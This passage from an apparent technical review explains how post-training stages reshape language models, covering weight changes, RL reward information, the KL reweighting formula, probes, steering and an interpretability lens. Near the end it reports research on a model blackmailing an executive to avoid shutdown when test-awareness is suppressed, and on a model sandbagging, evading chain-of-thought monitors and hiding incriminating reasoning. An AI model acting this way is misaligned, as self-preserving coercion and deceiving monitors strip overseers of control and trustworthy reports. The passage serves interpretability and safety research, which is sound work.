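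The stages can also be compared by how they change the weights. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) studied 12 sequences of models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate routes. Each route measures how far the incoming vector points in one direction, multiplies that by a strength called a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. Post-training can change the strengths, connect the routes differently, or use directions that the original matrix ignored.

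Training hardly changed the singular values. The cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training exceeded 0.9999 for every stage of SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues then restored the original singular values in the trained models and kept the other changes. They looked at 25 stages that had raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by at least a point. In 24 of them, the model with the original singular values scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one.

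This second result is weaker than it looks, because in all but two of the sequences the changes in strength made up at most 1.1% of the squared size of the update, and removing a random part of the same size did equally little harm. One of the remaining two gives clearer support, since removing the changes in strength lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of equal size lowered it by 15.2. The exception among the 25 stages was a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and often got stuck reconsidering its answer, with the average number of "Wait" tokens rising from 46.4 to 171.7.

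Where reinforcement learning followed SFT, it changed the weights far less than SFT did. Its update was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the combined update and nearly perpendicular to the SFT update, and in six of 12 cases it slightly reversed what SFT had done. In a controlled pair of runs from the same base model, however, the SFT and reinforcement learning updates were almost identical in size and direction. Qi and colleagues suspect that the data and the amount of computation matter more than the name of the method.

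A matrix's singular values can stay the same even when the function it computes changes greatly. Suppose one matrix turns (a, b) into (2a, b) and another turns it into (2b, a). Both have singular values of 2 and 1, but the second swaps the inputs. If a represented evidence for "yes" and b evidence for "no", the swap could reverse the model's answers.

The size of a weight update is also a poor measure of capability. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the weights can determine which one the model writes, and all the text that follows depends on that choice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, forcing the word "Alright" recovered about a third of the RLVR gain without changing any weights. Large updates can also have little effect. For example, rotating every hidden state and adjusting all the matrices to match would change the weights substantially but leave the output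 the same.

Qi and colleagues describe post-training as reorganising a structure that pretraining built. Their measurements fit this description, but reorganisation can still produce a new capability. For example, a model that can already compute f and g may need only a better connection between them to compute f(g(x)).

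## Why the stages differ

Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all adjust the same weights using gradients, so their different effects must come from the training text, the signal the model gets about that text, or the state of the model when the stage begins. Researchers have proposed explanations of each kind, and they disagree on how much post-training can add.

### Many writers, then one

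Next-token prediction rewards any feature of the hidden states that makes some token in the corpus easier to predict. Tracking whether a subject is plural helps the model predict verb forms, and storing where someone was born helps it predict biographies. Over trillions of tokens, even a rarely useful feature gets many updates.

Pretraining and SFT use the same loss, so the difference between them may come from the amount and variety of text. Pretraining text comes from a huge number of writers, and the base model has to infer from the prompt which kind it is continuing. SFT responses mostly imitate one kind, a helpful assistant. Suppose a base model imitates a careful expert 1% of the time and gets 90% of questions right when it does, but otherwise imitates writers who get 20% right. Its overall accuracy is 20.7%. If SFT raises the expert's share to 95%, accuracy rises to 86.5%, although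 the model has learned nothing about the questions.

If SFT only settled the model on the right speaker, hidden-state accuracy would stay about level and output accuracy would stop improving once that had happened. The Baichuan results roughly fit this pattern, but that SFT run was tiny. In larger runs, Raghavendra and colleagues saw reasoning errors keep falling long after formatting errors had levelled off, and Kaplan and colleagues taught a model thousands of new facts. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the SFT loss doesn't restrict where the responses come from. Imitating responses from a stronger model or a long search can teach a model a lot. So the "one speaker" account describes small, ordinary SFT datasets better than SFT in general.

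### One reward per response

In pretraining, each target is one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so it can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. Most tokens carry less because they are partly predictable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* adds a rough check based on storage. If GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, its weights have room for about 3 bits per token.

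In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a response of 10,000 tokens may receive a single reward of 0 or 1. On average, that reward provides at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.011 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, calculates information per unit of computation by multiplying the number of samples per unit by the information in each sample. He writes that for most of training, both are much lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

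This argument predicts that reinforcement learning needs very few adjustable parameters. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to each matrix the product of two much narrower ones, which at rank 1 are a single column and a single row. One run used 32 responses to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. As predicted, rank-1 LoRA, with 3 million parameters, performed as well as training all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. In SFT, low-rank versions fell behind once the dataset grew too large for them.

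The scarcity matters most for arbitrary facts. One SFT example supplies a random four-digit code, while a model that can only guess and receive a reward needs about 10,000 attempts on average to earn its first reward. The gradients differ in a similar way. For a one-token answer with probability *p*, SFT raises the answer's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, while reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest raises it, on average, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). The reinforcement learning update is therefore half as strong as the SFT update when *p* is 0.5, and a millionth as strong when *p* is one in a million.

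### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning nevertheless often produces large gains within a few hundred steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, while every reward concerns success at the task. The essay acknowledges that rewards are too sparse to teach a language from scratch. On this view, midtraining prepares a model for reinforcement learning by making success common enough to reward and by reducing how much the model still has to change.

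*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes a similar argument. When a model generates several responses to the same problem, the features that lead to success correlate with the reward, and the others average out. A written demonstration has no signal marking which of its features matter, so a model trained on it with SFT has to learn its wording along with its method.

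Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K while changing only 13 numbers (26 bytes). The model's reported score before training was 76%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91%, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%.

The starting score is doubtful, though. A table in the same paper lists the 7-billion-parameter model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and the 3-billion-parameter version at 76.0%. If 88.2% is right, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters added about three points and SFT made the model worse. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion, although the first and last figures come from another team's runs. Like the 190-byte program for Olmo 3 32B, this is evidence of elicitation,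 though the model had already been instruction-tuned.

The comparison with SFT is less clean because SFT trained the model on solutions from a dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. Running SFT on the model's own correct responses would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of where the solutions came from. The essay claims that this works less well than reinforcement learning, but gives no figures.

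### The reweighting formula

The optimum of the KL-penalised RLHF objective, which the first section stated without deriving it, gives another reason why the later stages might only bring out what is already there. For a single prompt, write π_ref(y) for the probability of response *y* under the reference model, usually the SFT model, and *r*(y) for its reward. The objective is to choose new probabilities π(y) that maximise

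Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

while still summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) spells out the derivation. Adding the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) enforces the sum, and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Therefore

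π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats RL with a KL penalty as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

Take β = 0.1 and a right answer whose reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. Its odds are multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000. An answer that starts at 0.01 rises to about 0.995, while one that starts at 0.000001 reaches only about 0.02. The outcome depends heavily on β:

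| Starting probability | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.995 | above 0.999 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.998 |

Li and Liu use the same formula to explain why new behaviour can seem to appear suddenly. A modest change in the reward or in β can make a rare response more likely than a common one, even though the model could already produce the rare one.

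The formula also predicts that responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so a strong penalty should preserve variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen2.5 model. At β = 0.3, solution variety on the PantryPlan task was 0.931, close to the initial 0.91, and pass@8 was 82.5%. On the MathIR task, pass@8 was 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% for a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training. With rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 28, so a poor result would be expected on a task where correct answers are rare.

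### Where the formula stops applying

Real training may not reach this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and the usual RLVR algorithms optimise approximations of the objective. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy, because the model stayed too close to its starting point. But with rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a rewarded response by about 72 billion at β = 0.04, so the limit must come from how training proceeds rather than from the optimum itself. One likely cause is that a response must be sampled before its reward can have any effect.

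A weak penalty allows larger changes, and many developers now use none, as in the RLVR stage of Olmo 3. Developers can also make the trained model the new reference and train it again. Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05. The one-in-a-million answer would have a probability of 0.02 after the first round and 0.998 after the second.

Improvements to single steps can also make a model likely to produce a long solution that it would almost never have produced before, so the same change can be described as "reweighting" or as "a new ability". In the ten-step example from the previous section, these improvements raised the success rate from about one in 170,000 to about 60%. The formula with β = 0.08 gives the same increase for a response that starts at that probability.

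The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. A model that improves at one step on easy problems may then solve harder problems on which it never earned a reward. The gains on chains of three problems in *Composition-RL* and on larger Countdown puzzles in the study by Park and colleagues are consistent with this. Earlier training still matters. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in synthetic tasks generalised to new kinds of problems when SFT had taught the separate skills, but poorly when SFT had taught whole solutions.

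Li and Liu define a model's "accessible support" as the set of responses it could produce within a realistic budget of samples and search. The budget is necessary because a softmax gives every sequence some probability, so every response is possible even before training. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes responses already in the set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. This distinction is sensible, but whether an ability counts as elicited or created can change with the budget, as results do with pass@k, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure the set.

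### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect pretraining to post-training through a related quantity that they can define exactly. For a number of attempts N, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = the share of responses drawn from the data for which p_data(y)/p_model(y) ≥ N

It counts responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better, despite the name.

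Suppose there are ten questions, each with one right response that the data always gives. Model A gives every right response a probability of 0.25. Model B gives nine of them a probability of 1 and the tenth a probability of about one in a million. Both models have an average loss of 1.39 nats per response. With one attempt per question, A scores 25% and B scores 90%. With 100 attempts, A solves nearly everything and B is still at 90%. At N = 100, the coverage profile is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. Reinforcement learning on A would have right responses to reward for all ten questions, but on B it would almost never have one for the tenth.

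Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also prove that next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss as training data grows. This requires the pretraining data to include good responses to the task. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

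The experiments used small models trained on a graph-reasoning task. Coverage predicted success over many attempts better than KL divergence from the data did, and coverage sometimes got worse while the divergence kept improving. Nobody can compute the coverage profile of an ordinary language model, because the true probabilities of web text are unknown, so pass@k has to serve as a proxy.

Evidence from real language models is therefore indirect. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that high scores after SFT did not reliably predict good results after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples, for instance, raised scores faster during SFT, but those scores did not predict later gains well. This fits the coverage account, since a model can improve its first answer while losing rarer ones. *Primitives and Paths* describes experiments in which reinforcement learning,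 applied directly to pretraining checkpoints, improved reasoning even in checkpoints from fairly early in pretraining. It could raise both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k, whereas SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of outputs.

### A theory of all three stages

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, ICML 2026) gives a mathematical account of why each stage needs different data. It studies a model that receives pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, and has to infer the weights. The model estimates them in a single step in pretraining, but in post-training it can refine its estimate over several steps, a rough analogue of written reasoning. SFT supplies a target for every step, while the stand-in for reinforcement learning measures only the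 error of the final estimate.

Skills correspond to directions in which the inputs vary. Suppose the inputs had variance *s* along one direction in pretraining, and the new task adds variance *d*. With long prompts, each reasoning step multiplies the error along that direction by about −*d*/*s*. If *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, half the error remains after one step and 0.4% after eight, so the pretrained model has an ability that shows up only when it can take more steps. If *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, each step makes the error ten times larger, and eight steps multiply it by 100 million. Balanced pretraining avoids leaving any direction with so little variance, and in this sense it creates abilities that post-training can activate.

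SFT can repair a neglected direction because it replaces the pretrained weights along the directions in its data and leaves the rest unchanged. The best examples are therefore those the pretrained model handles poorly. Extra data that varies along well-learned directions can damage them, so Javanmard and colleagues recommend small, carefully chosen SFT sets. When only the final error counts, the gradient contains the per-step factor raised to the number of steps, so it nearly vanishes if that factor is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and works best on tasks the model has already partly learned.

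The pattern also held in a one-layer model and in a GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million parameters, but both worked on the regression task, not on language. The case for small SFT sets also depends on the assumed interference, without which error rises to a peak and then falls as data grows. Raghavendra and colleagues found steady gains from more SFT data in real models. The stand-in for reinforcement learning reveals how far the final estimate is from the truth in every direction, whereas a real verifier often returns only right or wrong, so the theory can't explain any difference that comes from sparse rewards.

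*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses different equations, checked against simulations, and reaches partly similar conclusions. It finds that more pretraining data improves later performance along a power law and makes SFT less sensitive to wrong labels, and that starting with SFT improves the final result of reinforcement learning. Researchers could test whether the ICML theory applies to language by pretraining several small models on the same corpus with different amounts of algebra, then giving each the same post-training. If it does, the model with the least algebra should gain from a few hundred hard SFT examples but hardly at all from reinforcement learning alone.

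## Using the results to interpret and control a model

If a model gets too many questions wrong, testing probes, the output layer and the generated text on the same questions can help an experimenter decide what to try first.

| Result | First thing to try | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| No probe finds the right answer | Better data or more training | The probes were too weak, or the model can work out the answer in writing |
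| A probe finds it, but the output layer ranks a wrong answer higher | Fine-tuning or a steering vector | The probe learned the task from its labels, or a different prompt would fix the ranking |
| The output layer ranks it above the other candidates, but the model replies with something else | A different prompt or decoding rule | Choosing from a list of candidates is easier than the real task |

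More training is expensive, so it makes sense to try other methods first. In the puzzles that Han and colleagues used, probes at the end of the prompt did no better than chance, yet the model was right 98.7% of the time after reasoning in writing. Fine-tuning can be unnecessary even when a probe is perfect. With Qwen3-14B, averaging over both orders of the answer options removed most of the gap between such a probe and the model's own answers.

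If fine-tuning helps, the experimenter should check whether the gain holds on questions whose answers don't appear in the fine-tuning data, since the training may just have taught the model those answers.

In the test by Villuri and colleagues, the small Qwen model answered "YES" to every question about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and was right half the time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones in 96.4% of pairs, so more training isn't the first thing to try. The output layer's scores did so in 88.7% of pairs, so the ranking was mostly right and the cut-off was in the wrong place. The simplest fix is a decoding rule that answers "YES" only when its score exceeds the score for "NO" by more than a threshold chosen on separate questions. If the score differences for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would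 raise accuracy from 50% to about 80%. The same calculation gives about 90% for the probe, so fine-tuning or steering could recover roughly ten more points.

The threshold may not suit questions with different wording, and some of those ten points may come from what the probe learned from its labels. If the ten points still seem worth pursuing, one advantage of steering is that the experimenter can switch it off. But steering needs a direction that controls the answer, and further training may change that direction.

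### What carries over from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruction-tuned and SFT-only versions.

They first looked at where the models carry facts. They ran each model on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied one hidden state at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of which states affected the answer. For Llama, the maps for the base and instruction-tuned models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets, including one built from facts in the SFT data.

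These correlations may make the maps look more alike than they are. The researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, and on two datasets the largest remaining difference was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show where information passes during a run, not which weights store it.

Copying hidden states from a base model into its post-trained version nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, and that post-training also adds new ones.

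For truthfulness, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. They used the resulting direction as a probe and as a steering vector, and tested it on a kind of statement they hadn't used to compute it. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Llama model, with probe accuracy in percent. The steering score is the share of the possible shift between "TRUE" and "FALSE" that the vector achieved.

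| Statements about | Probe, own direction | Probe, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65 | 95.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.18 | 98.94 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73 | 92.18 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75 | 96.46 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18 | 95.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47 | 80.86 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

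The base model's direction worked about as well as the tuned model's own. Results were similar for the SFT version of Llama and the instruction-tuned Mistral. But the steering test allows only two answers, so the direction may work partly by making the model more likely to say "TRUE". The test doesn't show that steering would make longer answers more truthful.

Refusal gave a different result. The researchers also tested two more model families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. For each model, they computed a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then removed it from the hidden states on harmful requests or added it to them on harmless ones. The figures are the percentages of responses that began with a refusal.

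| Model | Harmful, unchanged | Own vector removed | Base vector removed | Harmless, unchanged | Own vector added | Base vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, so a base model's vector is of limited use afterwards. The Llama Instruct and Gemma results support this. However, removing the base vector cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, an exception that they don't acknowledge.

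The base Llama model may also have had no strong refusal direction. It refused 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own vector only lowered this to 17%. In a model that rarely refuses, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their topics.

The researchers also checked whether "entropy neurons" explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. These are units in the last feed-forward block that make the next-token probabilities more or less even without changing their order. In every pair of base and post-trained models, at least eight of the ten strongest entropy neurons were the same, so they probably don't explain the change in confidence.

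### Reusing a probe or a steering vector

Anyone who reuses a probe after another training stage should test it again on the new checkpoint's hidden states for labelled examples, and compare it with a probe newly trained on that checkpoint. The direction and the cut-off should be checked separately. Suppose a probe labels a statement true when the first number in the hidden state is above 0, and that number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If further training adds 2 to that number for every statement, the probe will label them all true, even though its direction still separates true statements from false ones. Moving the cut-off to 2 makes the labels correct again.

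A steering vector needs separate tests for adding and removing it. Adding the vector from the base model to the SFT version of Llama made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing the same vector did not change how often it refused harmful ones. The tests should also include a random vector of the same length, to check that the effect depends on the direction. For a behaviour that comes mostly from post-training, as refusal does, computing a new vector from the new checkpoint is safer than reusing the old one.

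### Predicting an output and controlling it

A direction can predict an output without controlling it, because the later layers may not use what the probe reads. The unused third number in the earlier toy model is an example.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, found a related mismatch between a model's internal vectors and the persona it expressed. They told Llama 3.1 8B to play a terse emergency nurse and asked it about a dead sourdough starter. As it wrote, they replaced the stored vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens with vectors from a run in which the model played an anxious coding graduate. They scored how much closer the stored vectors were to the graduate's run than to the nurse's. Replacing the vectors in layers 1 to 8 gave a score of 0.91 but almost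 none of the graduate's typical phrases, while replacing those in layers 9 to 20 gave a similar score, 0.89, and 15.5 such phrases per 100 words.

Copying the vectors into a layer nearly guarantees high scores there, so the useful finding is that the copied vectors changed the persona in some layers and not in others. This finding comes from one pair of personas, one question and ten short samples per setting.

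They also tried adding a steering vector at a single late layer. With the stronger of two methods, the hidden state moved back by 98% to 100% of the added amount at the next step, so the changes did not build up. A vector added at layer 28 of 32 can't affect the layers below it, so the next token's hidden state is computed almost afresh unless the vector changed the word. The result therefore doesn't show that the model counteracts steering. Steering at an earlier layer, as Du and colleagues did for truthfulness at layers 8 to 12, gives more of the network a chance to use the change.

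### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that affect what a model is likely to say. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, is a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the hidden state would change the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer, and the lens reads a hidden state h as

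token scores = W × normalised(J × h)

where W is the model's output layer. The logit lens is the same formula without J. In the earlier example where later layers swapped two numbers and the logit lens got every question wrong, J would perform that swap, and the Jacobian lens would get every question right.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the amounts of two of them in the hidden states and left everything else unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens ranks "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70% of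 the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

They then checked whether other directions for the same concept worked as well. They averaged hidden states to get a vector for each unspoken concept, and split it into a part made of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's lens directions at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to 6%. This result is more informative than the lens's link to speech, because the method selects directions by their effect on the output, which guaranteed some link to speech but not a role in these unspoken steps.

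Most of what the hidden states contain lies outside the lens directions, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The lens produces little readable output in the first third of the layers, and it can miss concepts that have no single-token name.

Changing a concept that the lens can read may change only some of the outputs that depend on it. The researchers gave the model passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, the lens ranked "Spanish" highly about equally often across tasks. Replacing it with "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it. The pattern held across eight passages. An experimenter who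 wants to steer a behaviour should therefore test the vector on that behaviour, because a vector that changes the model's answers about a behaviour may not change the behaviour itself.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps.

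Removing particular concepts can also show what good behaviour depends on. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses in which the model described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to the model's good behaviour.

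### Comparing base and post-trained models

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a post-trained model with its base model. In one prompt, the user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model, but "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model.

This difference seems to be evidence against the idea that post-training changes only expression, since it appeared before either model began to reply. But the base model may have represented the danger in a form that the lens can't detect. If a probe could separate safe doses from dangerous ones equally well in both models, post-training would only have made the information easier to put into words, as the Baichuan account predicts.

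In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about a named thing while copying an unrelated sentence. The thing usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five at some point in 93% of trials with the post-trained model, compared with 17% for the base model. The researchers suggest that the post-trained model may be monitoring its own thinking, but they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, caused these words to appear.

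Both comparisons concern internal readings, which aren't the same as what the models say about themselves. Gurnee and colleagues tested self-reports in the post-trained model by adding a concept's lens direction while the model read the prompt, then asking what it detected. The model named the concept in most trials. Running the same test on the base model, and counting false reports when nothing had been added, would show whether post-training improves self-reports.

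### Written reasoning as a window on the model

Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, or chain of thought. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company acknowledged that this monitoring had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. The overview gives no figures for the decline, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's description of it as "substantial".

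OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that it can hide its intentions, but provide little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Still, if a model can misbehave without writing anything incriminating, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that it behaved well.

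OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, because a model can do short calculations without writing them down. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the model wrote none of the intermediate steps, but the lens's top result was 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

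Monitoring hidden states could catch some of what written reasoning leaves out, but it can miss things too. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the directions their lens reads. They recommend using the lens alongside other methods.

Changes in model design could make written reasoning even less informative. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes hidden states through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.
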